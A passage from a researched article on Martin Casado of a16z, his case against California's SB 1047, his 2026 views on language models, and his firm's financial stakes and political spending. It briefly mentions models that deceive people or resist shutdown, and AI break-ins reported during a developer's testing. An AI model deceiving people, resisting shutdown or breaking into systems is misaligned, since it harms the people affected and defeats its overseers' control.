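Casado also complained to Krishnan that AI had become a "deus ex machina", an unspecified force that people move around to fit their argument. He traced the fear to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he loves but says describes an ideal AI, not any actual system. He compared the debate to the one over intelligent design, where someone who answers one objection to evolution immediately faces another.

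Casado has a point about the most extreme predictions, because no test of today's models can disprove a claim that a future system will kill everyone by means nobody can foresee. But SB 1047 did not depend on such a prediction. It named particular weapons and kinds of attack, and researchers can test whether a model helps with them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published lists of dangerous abilities they would look for, and Anthropic had promised to stop building larger models if it found such abilities and couldn't make them safe. Casado told Labenz that he fully supported these policies as long as they stayed voluntary.

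His own claims also shifted under questioning. He told Krishnan that the idea of language models developing an ability to reason had "largely been debunked". When Krishnan doubted that there was any consensus on this, Casado said instead that there was no strong evidence for the idea and a lot against it. Krishnan then mentioned research on a model trained on the board game Othello and said the question wasn't settled. Casado said this was "fair enough" but added that some specific claims about what models could do had been disproven.

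### Who should have to prove what

Casado argues that researchers should demonstrate a marginal risk, meaning a danger beyond what existing tools allow, before legislators write new rules for it. He could be right about this even if he is wrong about the pace of AI.

The best reason to agree with him is that a rule aimed at a poorly understood danger may miss it. On a16z's January 2026 podcast about regulation, he added that such a rule might encourage something worse. People have misjudged these dangers before. Casado recalled in *Fortune* that many had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Casado had made a similar mistake. While he was in Japan, a caller imitating his voice almost persuaded his father to pay $10,000 to get him out of prison. Casado blamed AI in a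 Twitter post, but he told Labenz that the police knew the group responsible, and that the voice was a person muffling their speech.

People outside the venture capital industry hold related views. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Amodei, who favors more regulation than Casado does, concedes that good policy was hard to design before anyone knew what form AI's effects would take.

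One objection to Casado's rule is that it doesn't specify where the evidence would come from. Developers control the most capable models and know the most about them. He wanted to fund research on marginal risk, but outside researchers can't test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. SB 1047 would have required developers to run tests and publish their testing methods, which would have produced some of the evidence he was asking for.

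If legislators start work only once a danger is proven, their law may also come long after the danger does. Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same period AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something that matches a country of geniuses.

Casado's argument from the Morris worm, his favorite precedent, also depends on society being able to recover from the first disaster. After the worm, people got their computers running again and the policy debate followed. Labenz compared the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which changes the DNA of one organism and its descendants, with a gene drive, which builds on CRISPR. A gene drive copies itself into both chromosomes of a pair and can spread through a whole population, so waiting to see what happens is much riskier.

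Casado "totally" agreed that a single mechanism with massive destructive power would justify different treatment, and mentioned his own work on nuclear weapons. But he saw no sign that computers could produce one. He said computer systems don't grow exponentially the way nuclear reactions and living things do. The Morris worm is a counterexample, because it spread by making copies that made more copies.

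Casado's burden of proof makes sense for a rule that stops a company from releasing a model, since such a rule can do damage if the danger turns out not to exist. It makes much less sense for a duty to test models or disclose the results, because regulators would use those results to find out whether the danger exists. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule, and Casado applied the same standard to the whole bill.

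Casado was more flexible on particular cases. Labenz described services that let an AI agent phone people and hold a conversation, and argued that the seller should make sure the service refuses "egregiously criminal requests". Casado called that "totally fair", but he would not extend the responsibility to makers of general-purpose models, whom he compared to makers of databases.

### What he thinks in 2026

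Casado's view of the technology has changed little. In March 2026 he interviewed Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist, for The a16z Show episode *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI*. Misra argues that language models perform Bayesian inference, meaning they start with a set of probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. After the word "protein", for instance, a model might give high probabilities to "synthesis" and "shake", and whichever comes next changes its predictions for the rest of the text. To test this, Misra and colleagues used computing power donated by a16z to train small models on tasks that had too many possibilities to memorize but whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. The transformers matched those probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit.

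Misra concluded that making models larger won't be enough to reach human-level general intelligence. He thinks they would also need to keep learning after training and to understand cause and effect. Casado agreed. He said people simplify the universe into a "manifold", a smaller space of concepts, and write it down. In his view, a model learns to move around in that space but can't create a new one the way Einstein did with relativity.

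The experiment is good evidence about how models update their predictions, but it doesn't show how much they can do. Misra's example from mathematics is already out of date. He noted that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used a model to find solutions to a problem but had to write the general proof himself. Seven months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

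Misra also said that when models deceive people or resist being shut down, they are reproducing stories from their training data. Casado did not challenge this. Misra may be right, but a model that sabotages a computer does the same damage whether or not it is reproducing a story.

Casado was slightly more open to regulating how companies build AI than his firm's slogan about regulating uses suggests. He said on the a16z podcast in January that "maybe you do want to regulate" development if someone first shows a risk that today's computer systems don't pose. His example was a system that nobody could contain, and he said nobody had shown anything like that. He stressed instead the danger that American academics and hobbyists were building on Chinese open-source models because legal uncertainty kept American companies from releasing strong ones.

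The break-ins that Anthropic described eight months later are far less serious than a system nobody can contain. But they show a problem with regulating only harmful uses. They happened during a developer's own tests, not because a customer misused a product, so a law limited to uses would cover them only if it counted testing as a use.

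## Whether his investments compromise his advocacy

Critics also say that Casado had a financial stake in the outcome. Lovely accuses people in the campaign against SB 1047 of choosing profits when faced with a choice "between truth and their personal profits". The article mainly targets a16z, but it also names Casado over the "black box" claim he had retracted. Neither Casado nor the firm responded to a request for comment. His financial interest is easy to show, but nobody has shown that it led him to say things he knew were false, which is a much more serious accusation.

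### What he stood to gain

Casado runs a16z's infrastructure practice, for which the firm raised $1.25 billion in 2024. Venture capital partners normally share in the profits from their firm's investments, so he gains personally when a16z's AI companies do well. These companies have included World Labs, which trains models to generate 3D scenes, and Cursor, a tool that writes code.

The sale of Cursor shows how much money can be involved. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that SpaceX moved in June 2026 to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. At that price, each 1 percent of the company was worth $600 million. Quartz (2026) reported that when SpaceX first announced its option to buy, a16z was about to join a funding round that valued Cursor at more than $50 billion. Dotan called the sale the biggest acquisition exit of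 all time. He added that OpenRouter, another AI company that a16z's infrastructure team had backed, had returned more than 50 times the investment in two years. Casado told Dotan that individual investors claiming deals is "a historical relic", so it would be wrong to credit either deal to him alone.

These sums don't measure what defeating SB 1047 was worth to him. In 2024 Cursor ran mostly on other companies' models, so the bill would have affected it mainly through them. World Labs was more exposed because it trains its own models. It had raised $230 million by September 2024, and would have crossed the bill's cost threshold by spending a little under half of that on computing for one model.

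Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, used the stock market as a rough test of how much was at stake. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, no more than the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before, so if investors had expected it to do serious damage, the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of that damage. The test is a weak guide to a16z's holdings, because the bill could have hurt young private companies without hurting Nvidia. But it suggests that investors did not see the bill as a threat to AI as a whole.

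### Fei-Fei Li's essay

The best-documented conflict involves Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs. On August 6, 2024, Li (2024) argued in a *Fortune* essay, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…*, that SB 1047 would hurt universities, the public sector and "little tech". A month earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) had used the same phrase in *The Little Tech Agenda* for the startups they promised to defend. Neither Li's essay nor its author note mentioned World Labs or a16z.

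Li approached a16z in 2023, and by early May 2024 the firm had joined her company's first funding round, according to three people quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Stanford AI leader Fei-Fei Li building 'spatial intelligence' startup* (2024). The firm declined to comment. Goldman (2024) repeated the news in *Fortune*'s newsletter, in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*, so the magazine had reported the connection three months before it ran the essay. In July the *Financial Times* reported that the company was worth more than $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024).

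The connection was public, but anyone who read only the essay would not have known about it. That mattered because Nancy Pelosi and a group of California members of Congress cited the essay in opposing the bill. According to reporting quoted by Astral Codex Ten, none of them mentioned a16z's investment.

Casado didn't mention his firm's investment in Li's company either. About two weeks after the essay appeared, he told Sriram Krishnan that the bill's supporters were mostly people outside California who would not have to live with the results. He dismissed two of them, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as "Canadian academics" with no experience in technology policy. He then cited Li as one of the credible Californians on the other side, and later named her again among the experts Wiener had ignored. He was arguing about whose opinion should count, so listeners needed to know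 about the investment.

He disclosed the connection in full on September 13, after the legislature had passed the bill but before the veto. He and a colleague announced the investment in *What's In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024), said they had known Li for nearly two decades, and noted that she had often advised a16z on AI. Casado had taken up "part-time residence" in the World Labs offices. Verdict names him among the investors who led the $230 million round. Investors often keep quiet about a company until it is ready to announce itself, which may explain the delay. But he could have left Li out of his list in August, or said she had ties to his firm.

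Fortune (2024) reported that after the veto, Newsom asked Li to lead a group of researchers working on new guardrails. In his December essay for Fortune, Casado appealed to "a highly respected collection of organized experts" who shared his view of marginal risk. He probably meant the academics behind Dawn Song's policy proposal, which Li had also signed. The magazine identified him as an a16z partner, but he did not discuss his investments in the essay.

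None of this shows that a16z's money shaped Li's opinion. McKay reports in *World Labs Emerges from Stealth with $230 Million to Build "Spatial Intelligence" AI* that Hinton, who supported SB 1047, also invested in World Labs, so people with a stake in the same company could disagree about the bill. Hinton's investment also weakens Casado's complaint that Hinton had nothing to lose in California.

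### How Casado answers

Near the end of the August interview, Krishnan joked about the "tech bro billionaires" whom people blamed for the opposition. "Nobody has told me to do this," Casado replied, referring to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a16z. He said he was not a billionaire, was not funding anyone else to fight the bill, and regarded it as "100% a personal issue". There is no evidence that he was following orders, but a partner who shares in the firm's profits has a financial incentive even without them. a16z was also campaigning against the bill at the time and, according to Lovely, had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

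His second answer is that he was fighting over cryptography and digital rights as a student, long before he had AI companies to protect. This is a good reason to think he is sincere, but a sincere person can still be slow to notice the flaws in an argument he profits from.

Casado acknowledged a broader bias at the *Fortune* conference in December 2024. According to Brice, he said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" and gave this as his reason for wanting to be only "a voice" in the debate. He hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers in future. This concedes most of what a fair critic would ask for, but he said it ten weeks after the veto. In August he had urged listeners to join the fight and had called only one of his opinions biased, the one about how little $100 million is for a startup.

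### Baptists and bootleggers

Casado thinks the other side has interests too. When Aarthi Ramamurthy asked him who was funding the bill, he called it a classic case of "Baptists and bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983, using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays as his example. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers welcomed them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Andreessen had already applied the idea to AI in 2023, when he argued that self-interested people had taken over honest worries about AI to get rules that suited them (Fortune, 2023).

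In Casado's version, the Baptists are people who fear AI will cause human extinction, and wealthy donors fund their work. He named Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, "to some extent", Reid Hoffman. He didn't accuse them of bad faith: "I think they really believe."

Pirate Wires (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Moskovitz, had given about $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Grants like these help explain the movement's great influence, but they don't affect whether it is right. Donors also have a different motive from investors, who expect a return. The donors did not act as a bloc either, since Astral Codex Ten lists Hoffman among the bill's influential opponents.

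Casado had more trouble finding the bootleggers. He turned first to Wiener, who had no obvious way to profit and who, Casado said, didn't understand the subject. Later he suggested Anthropic, because it spent heavily on safety, and said its proposals could be "good for Anthropic, but bad for the rest of us".

Anthropic may well have benefited, but the theory doesn't fit the rest of the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten went too far in concluding that this proved "exactly wrong" the people who called the bill a plot by big AI companies, because a large company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its smaller rivals more. Still, the bootleggers in the theory are supposed to want the law. Casado himself described Anthropic's letter about the bill as so noncommittal that it probably canceled itself out.

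### The dispute over Dan Hendrycks

Opponents of SB 1047 made a similar accusation against Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and launched publicly in July 2024. Pirate Wires reported the week of the launch that the tools seemed well suited to supplying the audit data the bill would require.

Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it would never be a compliance auditor and took no position on the bill. Hendrycks also announced the decision on X, according to Fortune (2024).

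Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity. It later corrected this, explaining that the Gray Swan stake he gave up was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity he says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. TIME reported that he advised xAI for $1 a year and held no shares, also to avoid conflicts of interest.

Casado did not mention Gray Swan to Krishnan, and he praised Hendrycks's research. He could not have resolved his own conflict of interest by giving up his stakes, as Hendrycks did, because owning parts of startups is his job. But he could have disclosed a stake whenever it was relevant, such as when he cited Li.

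### When the interest matters

Casado's investments do not make his arguments wrong. Anyone can read SB 1047 and check whether it would have covered a particular startup. His financial interest matters more when outsiders have to take his word for a claim, such as "100% of founders I've spoken to are against this bill".

Casado didn't say how many founders he had asked. Founders who wanted a16z's money had a reason to agree with one of its partners, and those who already agreed with him were probably more likely to raise the subject. Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the bill. Astral Codex Ten also cites a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among tech workers. Casado's claim may be true of the people he spoke to but not of founders in general.

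His job also let him see private companies' plans for training runs before the public could. This knowledge would have helped legislators choose a threshold, but they would have needed rough figures from him, and he gave none for any actual company.

a16z's claim to speak for small companies is harder to accept. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, writes that it "always rang hollow" because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. The firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, paid for Cursor in its own shares. These interests do not all point the same way, since xAI supported SB 1047 while OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Casado would add that startups need Meta's free models, so on open source the large company and the small ones want the same thing. That may be true of open source, but it gives small companies no assurance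 that a16z will take their side when their interests conflict with those of the large ones.

Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry. He argued that the light regulation the firm favors would help its profits. One of the companies, Doublespeed, runs thousands of fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people. Another hosts thousands of deepfake models, almost all of which imitate identifiable women. Johnston criticizes the firm, not Casado. Casado had told Krishnan that he might regulate deepfakes, though a strict rule on them could have cost his firm money.

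### After 2024

Casado kept speaking publicly about AI policy after saying that investors should not lead the debate. Besides the *Fortune* essay and the 2025 podcast by Casado and colleagues, a16z published *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, in which he explained one of the main principles of the firm's roadmap for federal legislation. This is all consistent with being "a voice" rather than leading a campaign. But he was now explaining his employer's official program, which makes his advocacy harder to describe as purely personal.

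The firm itself became much more active. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that Collin McCune of a16z said the aim was to support politicians who understood the promise of AI. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had a16z among its largest donors and had helped unseat a US senator critical of the industry in 2024. a16z had also backed a proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation, which failed in the Senate.

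The sharpest criticism of this spending came from John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired. *Former Andreessen Horowitz partner criticizes VC firm's anti-AI regulation efforts* (Capoot) reports that he left in 2025 after nearly 15 years. In June 2026, without naming Casado, O'Farrell wrote in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* that Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million, in his view "to intimidate politicians".

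O'Farrell's main example was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-sponsored AI regulation and was running for Congress. The super PAC spent $6 million on advertisements against Bores that barely mentioned AI. He also objected to the more than $3 million that Public First Action, a rival group backed by Anthropic executives, had spent to support Bores. O'Farrell understood the fear that bad regulation could cripple a valuable technology, but thought companies should respond by helping politicians and the public learn about AI.
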